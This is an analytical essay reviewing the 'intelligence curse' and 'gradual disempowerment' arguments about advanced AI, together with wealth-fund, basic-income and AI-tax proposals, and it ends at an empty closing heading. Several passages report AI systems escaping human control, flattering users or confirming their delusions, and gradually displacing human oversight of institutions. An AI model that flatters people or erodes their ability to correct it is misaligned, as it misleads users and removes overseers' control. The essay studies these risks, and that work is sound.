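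AI companies could still escape thin margins by making it hard for customers to leave. *Up the Stack* notes that business software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because switching is so difficult, and it interprets AI companies' recent strategies as attempts to copy them. The profits could also go to another part of the supply chain. Goldstein and Salib mention the firms that dominate advanced chipmaking, and they accept that competition between AI companies doesn't guarantee that the gains will go to ordinary people.

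Competition therefore weakens Drago and Laine's claim that AI companies will become the new oil barons, but the rest of their argument doesn't depend on a monopoly. A person whose work AI can do brings in no more tax if the AI is cheap than if it is expensive. And as in Nayebi's model, small profits would leave the state less to tax.

Existing institutions are a stronger reason for hope. Many oil states were poor when the oil money arrived, and their rulers neglected people who had never had good schools or pensions. Governments of rich countries would have to take these things away from people who already have them. Closing a school provokes more opposition than never building one, and people would have time to object while they still had jobs and votes.

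Supporting people would also cost less if machines made food, medicine and housing very cheap. A few rich people or officials with a slight concern for others could then support everyone. Drago and Laine could reply that this is charity, which the givers can end whenever they like. But they predict that the money will stop, and even a weak motive might keep it coming if the cost is tiny.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, put more trust in politics. They propose companies that AI systems run and humans own. To the worry that such companies would gradually disempower people, they reply that governments could tax them and distribute the money. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors or require licenses. These measures all depend on voters staying in charge, and Drago and Laine argue that they may not.

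### Lermen's objections

When Drago and Laine announced their series on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen made several objections in the comments. He doesn't believe the standard story of the resource curse, and he thinks Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove anything.

Drago answered with passages from scholars who trace the curse to the source of a state's revenue. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued in 1997 that countries that depend on the same export develop similar weaknesses in government, even if they differ in other respects. The sociologist Miguel Centeno described Peru's dependence on guano, bird droppings that nineteenth-century farmers used as fertilizer. The income let Peru abolish a tax that fell heavily on the poor, but it also let the state borrow recklessly and put off building a modern tax system.

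These passages show that serious scholars share Drago's explanation, but not that it is right. Oil can also do damage without changing anyone's motives. Its price swings wreck budgets, and large oil exports push up the currency, which makes a country's other exports too expensive to sell, an effect economists call Dutch disease. To the extent that oil states suffer for these reasons, their experience is little evidence about AI. Karl did argue that bad institutions partly cause such economic troubles. But she made an exception for countries where "significant state building has occurred" before the exports began, and that exception would cover most of the countries now leading in AI.

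Lermen also objects that the scenario seems to assume AI will stop improving at a convenient point. An AI that could do every job could also design weapons. He expects companies to keep building smarter systems they barely understand until those systems escape control and get rid of us, so he finds it hard to worry about jobs.

Laine replied that the argument doesn't require AI to stop improving, since jobs don't come back when AI gets smarter. He agreed that AI able to run the whole economy would be dangerous. If a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone in 2027, he wrote, the intelligence curse will never happen. Otherwise, people could still face a coup, or states that fight each other with AI and have little reason to protect their own citizens.

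Laine's reply successfully defends working on the problem. Lermen could still be right that loss of control over AI is more likely and would come first. The history of oil states can't help settle this, because oil has no goals and can't act against people.

Another critic in the same discussion thought that economic incentives are too weak and slow to matter much compared with coups, propaganda and lobbying. Laine conceded that competition between states usually takes a long time to eliminate the generous ones, but he expects AI to speed everything up. He added that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role. That seems right, although preventing a coup requires different measures from preserving employment.

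### Avert, diffuse, democratize

Drago and Laine don't think the intelligence curse is inevitable. They see two real ways to escape the resource curse: governing as well as Norway does and building an economy that needs its people. Their three-part program draws on both.

The first is to avert AI catastrophes by building better defenses against threats such as engineered diseases and cyberattacks. This is worth doing anyway, but people also often cite the risk of catastrophe as a reason to put AI under the control of one government or a few companies, and Drago and Laine want to weaken that argument.

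They would then diffuse AI, or get it into ordinary people's hands. In the short term, they want developers to build tools that make workers better at their jobs instead of replacing them. In the long term, they want each person to have AI that serves that person's own goals. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* also compares AI to a resource and recommends making it available to everyone. Finally, Drago and Laine would democratize institutions, tying them more closely to people's needs before economic incentives start to pull them away from those needs.

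Diffusion is the most original part of the program and the easiest to doubt. A tool can keep people relevant only while a person with the tool does better than the tool alone. In chess, teams of humans and computers could beat the best computers in the mid-2000s. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. Companies would have strong reasons to seek the same result in other kinds of work, and records of people using AI could help them train systems that work without human help.

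Drago and Laine hope that long-range planning, taste and local knowledge could keep humans better than AI at running companies for years. They may be right, but most people are not chief executives. The hope also depends on AI finding these skills difficult, which nobody can control by choosing to build different tools.

Giving everyone a personal AI would not solve the problem either. Suppose your AI agent earns $5 an hour doing legal work. If anyone can rent an equally good agent, competition will push its pay down to roughly the cost of running it, perhaps $4.95, and you will keep five cents an hour. The person who owns the chips and the power station could earn much more. People would need to own some of that machinery, and their income would then come from their property rather than from useful work.

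Still, if the tools kept most people employable for another ten years, those people would have ten more years to demand stronger institutions through strikes, taxes and votes. By comparison, Norway had more than sixty years of democracy before it found oil.

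## Gradual Disempowerment: how losses in one system spread to others

Drago and Laine expect whoever controls AI to stay powerful while everyone else loses influence. Kulveit and his co-authors think the people in control could lose their power too, without anyone planning it. Each company and government would adopt AI for sensible reasons of its own, and together they would create a society that people could no longer steer.

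Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these systems in two ways: through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and by doing the work and thinking that keep the systems running.
3. If AI does the work and thinking instead, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
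4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so when people lose influence over one, they may lose influence over the others.
6. Losing influence over all of them would probably leave people unable to command resources or affect events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

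Almost everyone agrees that economies and governments affect each other. There is more disagreement about whether people lose influence when AI does their work, and the evidence from strikes, elections and oil states is mixed.

### Explicit and implicit control

Voting, boycotts and strikes are forms of explicit control, because people use them on purpose. Implicit control exists because institutions can't run without people, who bring their own needs and opinions to work.

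Suppose a town's water turns brown. Residents can vote out the mayor, which is explicit control. But the engineers at the waterworks drink the same water, and they would probably fix the problem long before the election. If AI systems ran the waterworks, residents could still vote, but nobody running it would have a personal reason to care about the water. Fewer people would also be working there who could tell residents what had gone wrong.

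Explicit control often depends on implicit control, as a strike depends on the employer's need for workers.

Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the importance of implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it, which also makes their claim hard to test. An AI system that doesn't drink the water could still run the waterworks well if someone gave it good instructions and checked the results. The town would then depend entirely on those instructions and checks.

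### From lost wages to lost influence over production

Competition starts the process, because a company that has people check every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that lets AI decide. Once a developer has trained an AI system, running another copy needs only computing power, whereas a new employee may need years of training. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow wage and safety laws for human workers, while few comparable rules apply to AI.

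Expectations can speed this up. If students think AI will soon translate documents well, fewer of them will train as translators. Firms that can't find translators will then buy the AI sooner. Kulveit and his co-authors call this anticipatory disinvestment.

The first companies to hand over decisions to AI will probably be glad they did. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes in its profile of the problem how they might later struggle to take those decisions back. In its example, a company's board tries to overrule its AI system, and the share price plunges because the AI had the better strategy. The directors can still give orders, but going against the AI's advice does the company serious financial harm.

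Wages pay for most of what people buy, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output in the United States, so companies mostly produce what households want. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output and households buy 70. AI then raises output to 1,000, but wages disappear, and households living on dividends and benefits buy 140. They can buy twice as much as before, but their share of output has fallen to 14%. The other 860 goes to data centers, power stations, robots and other things that companies and governments order.

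A low share doesn't prove that people have lost control. Chinese households buy only about 40% of what their country produces, but other people still decide what happens to the rest. Control depends on who decides what to do with the 860. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make more and more of these decisions, such as which projects to fund and which suppliers to use. AI could also influence how households spend their 140. If people let AI agents do their shopping, food companies will try to get the agents to choose their products.

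### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The economy is one of three systems in which people could lose influence. Kulveit and his co-authors describe both relative and absolute disempowerment in each.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People may be richer than today, but AI systems direct most investment and production | People can't afford necessities, or companies stop making them because too few customers can pay |
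| Culture | Human art and traditions flourish, but AI systems produce most of what people read and watch | People can't follow or shape the culture around them, and harmful ideas spread anyway |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but officials mostly approve what AI systems draft | People live under laws they can't understand, and the government treats them as a nuisance |

Relative disempowerment might feel like a golden age, with fast growth, little crime and efficient public services. This would make the loss of influence hard to notice. Kulveit and colleagues still consider it an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct the new wealth towards their own purposes. Someone who mostly wants a comfortable life might not mind.

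In the absolute case, AI would make mental work cheap, so a person might have endless entertainment and excellent medical advice but be unable to pay for food or a home. This would be especially likely if AI companies wanted the land and energy that food and housing require.

### How a loss spreads

Suppose a freight company replaces its 10,000 drivers with AI. It spends some of the savings on lobbying against a bill that would require a human in every truck, and some on advertisements that portray human drivers as dangerous. The drivers' union would normally fight back, but it has lost its members and their dues. The bill fails, and the public starts to see human driving as reckless.

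Other freight companies now have to automate to compete, so more drivers lose their jobs. The government collects less tax from drivers and more from freight companies, and ministers listen to the companies more carefully when the next bill comes up. Nobody involved wants to disempower humanity. The first company wants lower costs, and what it says in its advertisements may be true.

Kulveit and his co-authors cite the tobacco industry as an example of a business that used its wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. That influence didn't last. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12%, after doctors, journalists and state governments turned against the industry. Kulveit and his co-authors agree that the connections between systems can help people as well as harm them. But the campaign against smoking relied on people in hospitals, newsrooms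 and courts, and AI could replace many of them too.

Ideas that ruined the communities that held them have tended to die out with those communities, but AI systems could keep producing culture that spreads an idea even if it harmed people. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, the researcher Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that this is a new danger but argues that people with money would still choose what to watch and read, and would copy neighbors who were visibly doing well. Kulveit answers in the comments that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it can influence their choices. Davidson responds that humans would own the AI systems producing it. Human ownership would protect people only if the owners wanted something better for them than whatever sells.

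### The shifted burden

Kulveit and colleagues argue that replacing lost wages with a government income funded by taxes on AI would move the problem from the economy to the state.

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and pays $10,000 of it in tax. If she emigrates, the government loses $10,000 a year. If she instead loses her job to AI, and the government pays her $30,000 a year from a tax on AI companies, it would save $30,000 a year if she emigrated. Both figures leave out what the government spends on roads and other services. After losing her job, she depends on the government for her income, and the government no longer has the tax on her wages as a reason to protect it.

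The payment solves her immediate problem, but she now depends on a government that no longer needs her. Officials can threaten to cut her income, and she has lost influence over them. Her security rests on elections, courts and the goodwill of officials, and AI may be weakening both elections and courts.

The same thing can happen when people use the state to protect culture. A government that can block manipulative AI content also has more power over what its citizens hear about the government.

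In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud added that a fixed budget for payments would set citizens against each other. A larger benefit for one person could leave less for a neighbor, which isn't usually true of wages. Officials would also have to decide whose way of life deserved support. He conceded that people could demand a bigger budget together, so the contest need not be entirely zero-sum.

Davidson questions whether the burden shifts. Property already depends on the state to enforce it, so he doesn't see why living on investments would make people more dependent than they are today. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf said that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. That seems right, because being able to earn again the next day protects people against many kinds of theft and bad government.

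A government payment can replace a wage in full without replacing the security that came with being useful. That isn't a reason to withhold payments, which would leave people with nothing. People who owned investments outright would depend less on the government's annual budget.

### Could the people in charge lose power too?

Kulveit and colleagues think that even the small group Drago and Laine expect to win might end up with little real power.

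Davidson finds that hard to believe. Machines that replace workers don't have to be paid, so the income would go to their owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies would leave them little to save. Davidson expects wealth and power to become extremely concentrated, but still held by humans. Most people would lose influence, much as Drago and Laine predict, but presidents and chief executives would keep theirs.

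Duvenaud replies that ownership has failed to protect powerful people before. English aristocrats owned most of the land and had the best political connections, yet the Industrial Revolution made other people rich. British kings once held great power. As Kulveit noted in his reply to Davidson, the tax office still collects money in His Majesty's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. The owners of a machine economy could similarly become figureheads.

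A commenter on Davidson's post objected that kings lost power partly through violence. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II fled when an army invaded and his own nobles turned against him. Later kings gave up power peacefully, partly because they knew what could happen if they refused. The commenter thinks this looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of power. Aristocrats are a better example of gradual loss, but many stayed rich for another century, and their new rivals were human.

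In his stronger argument, Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than any particular person in it. They would follow its rules and protect its interests, and officials would increasingly approve whatever the systems proposed. If the systems instead served one person, such as the president, the republic would become a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice they were losing control and change the AI's goals. They might try, but officials today often can't change an agency's direction either, and future officials might understand even less of how the agency worked.

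Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether the argument depends on AI alignment failing. Davidson thinks it does, unless the outcome is that a few humans end up in control. He guesses that a world where alignment succeeds and *everyone* still loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit thinks the argument holds even if alignment succeeds, as long as "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves. He accepts that alignment would solve the problem if it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want.

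The disagreement is therefore partly about what "aligned" means. An AI that obediently maximizes a company's profits counts as aligned in Kulveit's sense, but it could still do a lot of harm to people outside the company. The company's owners would still be in charge, though, so this example supports the Intelligence Curse better than it supports the claim that all humans lose power. "Gradual Disempowerment" gives a good account of how most people might become powerless, but it is much vaguer about how the last few would.

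The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz broadly accepts the paper's argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He doubts that humans would survive such a process for long and knows of no good solution. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post made a more specific form of the alignment objection, replying that corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it, would solve exactly this problem. Corrigible AI would certainly help people who noticed that something was wrong and agreed on what to change, but it would do less for people who had no access to the controls.

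### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

If AI systems are honest and very capable, a president could ask one whether the country was on course to lose control of its future. Davidson thinks leaders would want to know and could then cooperate to prevent it. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so few people would have to agree. He also points out that a gradual process, unlike a sudden takeover, gives people time to study the problem and respond.

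"Gradual Disempowerment" gives reasons to doubt that a warning would be enough. Two rivals may both want to slow down but disagree about how to share the benefits. A leader might knowingly accept a deal that left him rich and powerful for a hundred years and put AI in charge afterwards. If safer AI turned out to be less capable, companies might know how to build it and still choose not to. Political leaders already ignore good advisers and appoint bad ones.

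Davidson himself raises a further reply. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, so companies may stop selling AI that gives unwelcome warnings. He is not convinced by this reply, because company employees would have strong reasons to want honest AI for their own use.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence about what users like. Sharma, McCain and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two work at Anthropic.

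They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't their own, or acts against their own values. They mostly measured the *potential* for this, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next. For example, an AI that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot has severe potential to distort that user's beliefs.

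This severe form appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that a user had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it because the words didn't feel like theirs. The real rates may be higher, since people who regret taking advice don't always return to say so.

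Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Claude itself rated the conversations, and its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a fairly lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kinds of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which is the finding most relevant to Davidson's argument. A company that trained its AI to maximize approval might therefore end up with a worse adviser. But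 people who enjoy flattery about their love lives may still want the truth about a threat to their country.

The study counts people as situationally empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values, so we can learn little from it about power in society. A prisoner could meet that definition, and so could a jobless citizen with an honest AI adviser, even if no politician ever listened to her. The rates were also very low for software development, where people often use AI for work.

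Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link to the larger argument. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams win but their work reflects the AI's values more than those of their human members, the economy and culture could start to drift away from human values while people still have jobs. Nobody has yet measured whether this is happening.

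### What could stop the losses from spreading

Another objection, from Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that scenarios like Kulveit's contain only feedback that makes matters worse, as in the freight example, and none that slows the process down. He considers it unrealistic that people in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without seriously fighting back, since people have often resisted or redirected new technologies.

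People also react to what they expect. A rumor that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will take most jobs could lead to strikes or new laws well before it does, while workers still have leverage. The outcome could then differ between countries, or suddenly reverse. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a sharp break in society caused by people anticipating powerful AI, whether or not it ever arrives.

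He is right that the paper says much more about how losses build up than about who would resist them, but Kulveit and his co-authors do consider resistance. They expect companies and countries that refuse to replace people to lose out to those that replace them, so a country might preserve its citizens' influence but end up too weak to matter. How often this happens depends on how fierce the competition is. Many countries have kept expensive labor and environmental laws for decades despite foreign competition, although AI could make such choices much more expensive.

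*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to model one way that resistance could fail. In the model, governments spend their money and staff on visible crises, so the experts who plan for the long term leave. Officials hand more decisions to AI, and eventually nobody in government knows enough to challenge it. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity to govern falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a formal right to contest AI decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it.

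These figures aren't forecasts. Sahoo's conclusion follows largely from the assumption that governments find it very hard to rebuild lost expertise. Governments have sometimes rebuilt it quickly, usually after a war or disaster frightened them.

Duvenaud told Wiblin in August 2025 that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, meaning a world where almost everything he values has been destroyed. The figure is one author's judgment, and it covers more than gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people gradually lose some influence and then lose control of AI more suddenly.

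Duvenaud's estimate of the chance of doom also depends heavily on his values. He expects competition to replace humans with something better at competing, and he counts that as doom even if the replacements are fairly interesting. He said his estimate would fall to 5 or 10% if he thought a flourishing world of such beings was a good outcome.

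## Whether welfare payments and shared ownership would protect people

Someone who loses her wage to AI and gets a government payment instead depends on that payment for her security. How well any scheme meant to replace wages protects people therefore depends on who could cut it, how quickly, and what the people living on it could do in response. The table gives rough answers under present American law.

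| Design | Who can cut it | How quickly | What recipients can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income paid from taxes | Congress and the president | Months | Vote |
| Dividend from a public wealth fund | Whoever sets the payout | One budget | Vote, or sue if a constitution protects the money |
| Personally owned shares | Congress, by taxing them; the company, by paying no dividend | Years for a tax, days for a fall in price | Sell, sue, or vote the shares if they carry votes |
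| Personal share of computing power | The company running the machines | At once | Sue for breach of contract |
| Payments funded by a tax on AI use | Lawmakers, or companies that hide the use | Months | Vote |
| Rules that keep people in work | Lawmakers and regulators | Months to years | Vote, or strike while the rule stands |

### A basic income paid from taxes

Congress would set the amount of a basic income by an ordinary law, and a later Congress could lower it the same way. Depending on the program's design, benefits could also shrink without a vote. A program that needs new money every year stops if Congress fails to agree. Social Security doesn't need a yearly vote, but its payments fall automatically if its trust fund runs out. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, warn that recipients face a 22% cut if Congress doesn't cover the shortfall expected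 by 2032. A payment fixed in dollars also loses value to inflation. At 3% a year, $12,000 buys about a quarter less after ten years.

Courts would do little to protect welfare payments. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, paid Social Security taxes for 19 years. In 1956 the United States deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1960, ruling that workers have no property right to their benefits because Congress must be free to change them. Since 1970, officials have had to offer a hearing before they take welfare from a particular person, but Congress can still cut benefits for everyone.

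Paying everyone gives some protection, because a cut would anger the whole electorate and officials couldn't easily single out their critics. But politicians can use a universal payment to buy votes. In September 2026, President Trump promised $5,000 to every adult citizen if Republicans held both houses of Congress. Rowland (2026), in *Trump’s $5,000 Dividend Proposal Uncertain Following Midterm Elections*, reports that Democrats won both and that nobody had received the money. One round would have cost about $1.2 trillion, roughly seven times the year's revenue from customs duties, which Trump had said would fund it.

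The offer didn't win the election, which is mildly reassuring, but most of the voters who turned it down had other income. People with no wages would find such an offer, or a threat to end their payments, much harder to ignore.

### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the money. The constitution forbids the state to spend the principal, but it doesn't guarantee a dividend. An ordinary law created the dividend by setting aside about half of the fund's average yearly earnings over five years and dividing the money among the residents who qualified.

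Under Alaska's formula, the 2016 dividend would have been about $1.36 billion, or roughly $2,050 a person. But oil prices had collapsed, and the state was several billion dollars short. In June, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, and each person received $1,022 that autumn. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters had opposed spending the fund's earnings on the government.

A state senator and two former legislators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. The state constitution forbids most laws that reserve revenue for one purpose, so the court held that the dividend formula wasn't binding. Legislators had to approve the dividend every year, and the governor could veto it.

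Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in October 2018, far behind in the polls, though the resignation of his lieutenant governor a few days earlier had also hurt him. Mike Dunleavy won after promising a full dividend and repayment of the missing money, but the legislature wouldn't pay it. When Dunleavy made deep cuts to the budget in 2019, including to the state university, tens of thousands of Alaskans signed a petition to recall him. The state has never gone back to the old formula. In 2025 it paid a dividend of $1,000, while the formula would have given well over $3,000.

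Alaskans lost half of a very popular dividend within months, and punishing the governor didn't restore it. Schools and the university needed the same money, and the state has no income tax. Richer residents also had a reason to prefer a smaller dividend to a new tax. A cut of $1,000 a person costs a family of four a tenth of its income if it earns $40,000, but only a hundredth if it earns $400,000.

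Alaska has paid some dividend every year for more than four decades, and its fund is intact, as optimists can point out. But while the state's constitution protects the fund's principal, the dividend rested on an ordinary law, and the state cut it. The people who lost money could vote, and most of the adults had jobs. People living entirely on a dividend would have suffered far more from the same cut and had fewer ways to resist it.

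### A fund that owns AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to create a similar fund from AI companies' stock. His bill, described in TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, would make companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue hand over half of their stock. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and would pay out 5% a year, a little over $1,000 for each American. Schena (2026) cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported such a transfer, but TAG24 gives the bill virtually no chance of passing.

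A thousand dollars a year is a useful supplement, but nobody could live on it. Paying each person $12,000 a year would require $240,000 of investments per person at a 5% payout, or about $82 trillion for the whole country. AI companies would have to become more than ten times as valuable before half of their stock could pay everyone $12,000 a year.

The payment would also rise and fall with their share prices. The American government bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the stake's value rose as high as $61 billion and then dropped to about $41 billion within weeks. If Sanders's fund fell by a third, the dividend would drop from about $1,030 to $690. Norway spreads its fund across thousands of companies to reduce this risk.

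Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed that the largest AI companies give the government 5% of their stock, worth about $800 billion. Hill and Menke object that a fund of these shares would run down. They calculate that selling a tenth of the shares each year would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years if the price rose 10% a year. That is around $410 per American per year, and the payments would end after ten years. They want a permanent fund that renews itself, as Norway's does.

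Even Hill and Menke, who advocate a public fund, have other uses for the money. They judge these plans partly by whether they could cover the national debt and the shortfall in Social Security. Alaska's dividend lost out to competing uses like these.

### Shares and computing power of one's own

An alternative is to give people the shares directly. The United States already does a little of this. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. Anthropic (2026) wants to make these "Trump accounts" permanent and extend them to young adults and workers whose jobs AI threatens, and eventually to every working-age adult. Companies could contribute AI stock to the accounts.

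Shares are harder to take away than benefits. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and courts enforce this. But Congress can tax property. Sanders's bill would take half of the AI companies' stock through a tax, and if the courts allowed that, a later Congress might try to take shares from citizens' accounts the same way.

People can also lose their shares by selling them. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many were poor and sold the vouchers for a little cash, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people could not then use their savings in an emergency. Anthropic's proposal lets people withdraw money for retraining, which is sensible unless AI takes the new job too.

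Anthropic admits that the accounts grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses that come soon. A single deposit of $1,000, growing 7% a year after inflation, would take 81 years to reach the $240,000 needed to pay out $12,000 a year.

Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might instead receive a share of an AI system's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. Being able to use the share directly is a practical advantage, but the company would still run the machines, and it could cut off a customer more easily than a government could seize a shareholder's stock. Computing power also gets cheaper. If a person could rent out her share for $500 a month and the price halved every year, she would get about $62 a month after three years, unless her share kept growing.

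### Taxing AI where people use it

A tax on AI use could fund any of these payments. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write and that AI companies charge for. If a customer buys $1 worth of tokens and the rate is 10%, the company owes 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer is. The company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data center abroad, and countries without an AI industry would get some revenue.

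Companies might report fewer tokens than they sold. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud providers running the models keep their own counts. If that failed, officials would charge a standard rate based on average use of that kind of model, an idea taken from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods aren't reliable yet. A company running an open model on its own machines could also avoid the whole system.

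A larger gap in the proposal is that it would not discourage businesses from replacing workers with AI, which is what worries people. To avoid deterring investment, Irwin and his co-authors would tax only final consumers, so a business that buys AI instead of hiring a bookkeeper would pay no tax on it. An ordinary sales tax on what the business sells would recover some of the money.

They also argue that their token tax is steadier than a tax on computation. If a company makes its model twice as efficient, a computation tax brings in half as much for the same answer, while the number of tokens stays the same. However, they set the token tax as a percentage of the price, so if the efficiency gain and competition halve the price, it brings in half as much too.

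Small countries may struggle to impose such a tax. Canada scrapped its tax on digital companies in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did with its AI Act.

### Keeping people in work by law

Governments could also try to prevent the job losses. Anthropic suggests tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles when they adopt AI, though it warns that similar schemes have propped up weak firms and attracted fraud. Such credits become more expensive as AI gets cheaper. If AI can do a $50,000 job for $45,000, a $5,000 credit is enough to save the job. Once AI can do it for $1,000, the credit has to be $49,000, which means the government is paying nearly all of the worker's wage.

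A law can require employers to use human workers. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own gas since 1949, and the ban has kept attendants in work for more than 75 years. Union agreements and some state laws also made American railroads employ firemen on diesel locomotives for years, even though diesels had no fire to tend. The railroads objected, and Congress sent the dispute to arbitration in 1963. The arbitrators let the railroads eliminate most of the jobs.

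Rules like these can preserve some of workers' leverage as well as their income. As long as the law requires a person in the cab, train crews can stop the trains by staying home. But that power depends on the law, which a government could suspend during a strike.

### What basic-income trials can show

Researchers have tested basic income many times, mostly to find out whether people stop working. In Finland, 2,000 unemployed people received €560 a month for two years, and in the second year they worked about six days more than a comparison group. They were also more satisfied with their lives. In an American trial by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people who received $50 a month. Their stress fell at first, but the improvement faded after a year.

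In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave some villages a lump sum and others monthly payments lasting either two or twelve years. People who got the lump sum or expected twelve years of payments started more businesses than those who expected two. The results suggest that people use money better when they can count on it.

These findings about recipients are useful, but they can't show how a government would treat a population whose work it no longer needed. The participants lived in societies that depended on human work, and most could still get jobs. The sponsors had nothing to gain by threatening them. A randomized trial couldn't settle the question, because researchers can't randomly choose which governments stop needing their citizens.

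Ontario's basic income trial unintentionally showed how much recipients depend on political decisions. The provincial government enrolled about 4,000 people in 2017 and promised them three years of payments. During the 2018 election, the Conservatives said they would let the trial finish. They won in June and canceled it at the end of July. Recipients went to court, but the judges said they couldn't overturn a government's decision about how to spend public money. The payments stopped in March 2019.

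### What companies and governments proposed in 2026

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* in April 2026. The Decoder reports that the paper recommends a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes on top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay. On its website, OpenAI calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory."

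Anthropic's June framework ties its advice to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, it recommends the investment accounts, job-retention credits and insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs. At around 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and pay for basic needs when those benefits run out. It would also support rules to slow the replacement of workers, provided they apply to every company, since a company that slowed down alone would lose its customers to competitors.

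If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, Anthropic would consider a basic income, wealth funds and taxes on AI use. But it says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case, when people would be most dependent. Dario Amodei went a little further that month, saying in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) that a basic income paid for by AI companies or a higher capital gains tax could become necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor.

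According to the framework, some early measures could do harm later. Job-retention credits, for example, tie income more closely to employment, but if most people will have no jobs, they will need income that doesn't depend on having one.

American officials disagree about what to do with any shares in AI companies. TAG24 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to put them into the children's accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a wealth fund. The government has announced 43 deals involving stakes in companies, worth around $30 billion according to Mint, but has no chief investment officer to manage them. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a levy on AI companies to support displaced workers.

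In November, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told two ministries to study an AI wealth fund and mentioned Sanders's plan as one model. Anews' *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens* (2026) adds that his government has already set conditions for Google's investment there, including about $146 million for water infrastructure and AI training for 1,000 young people. Malaysia got these modest gains while Google still wanted something from it.

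Of these American plans, only the children's accounts were law at the beginning of December 2026, and Congress had created them before most of the others existed. More of the plans could become law after Democrats take control of both houses in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote.

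### Asking while people still have leverage

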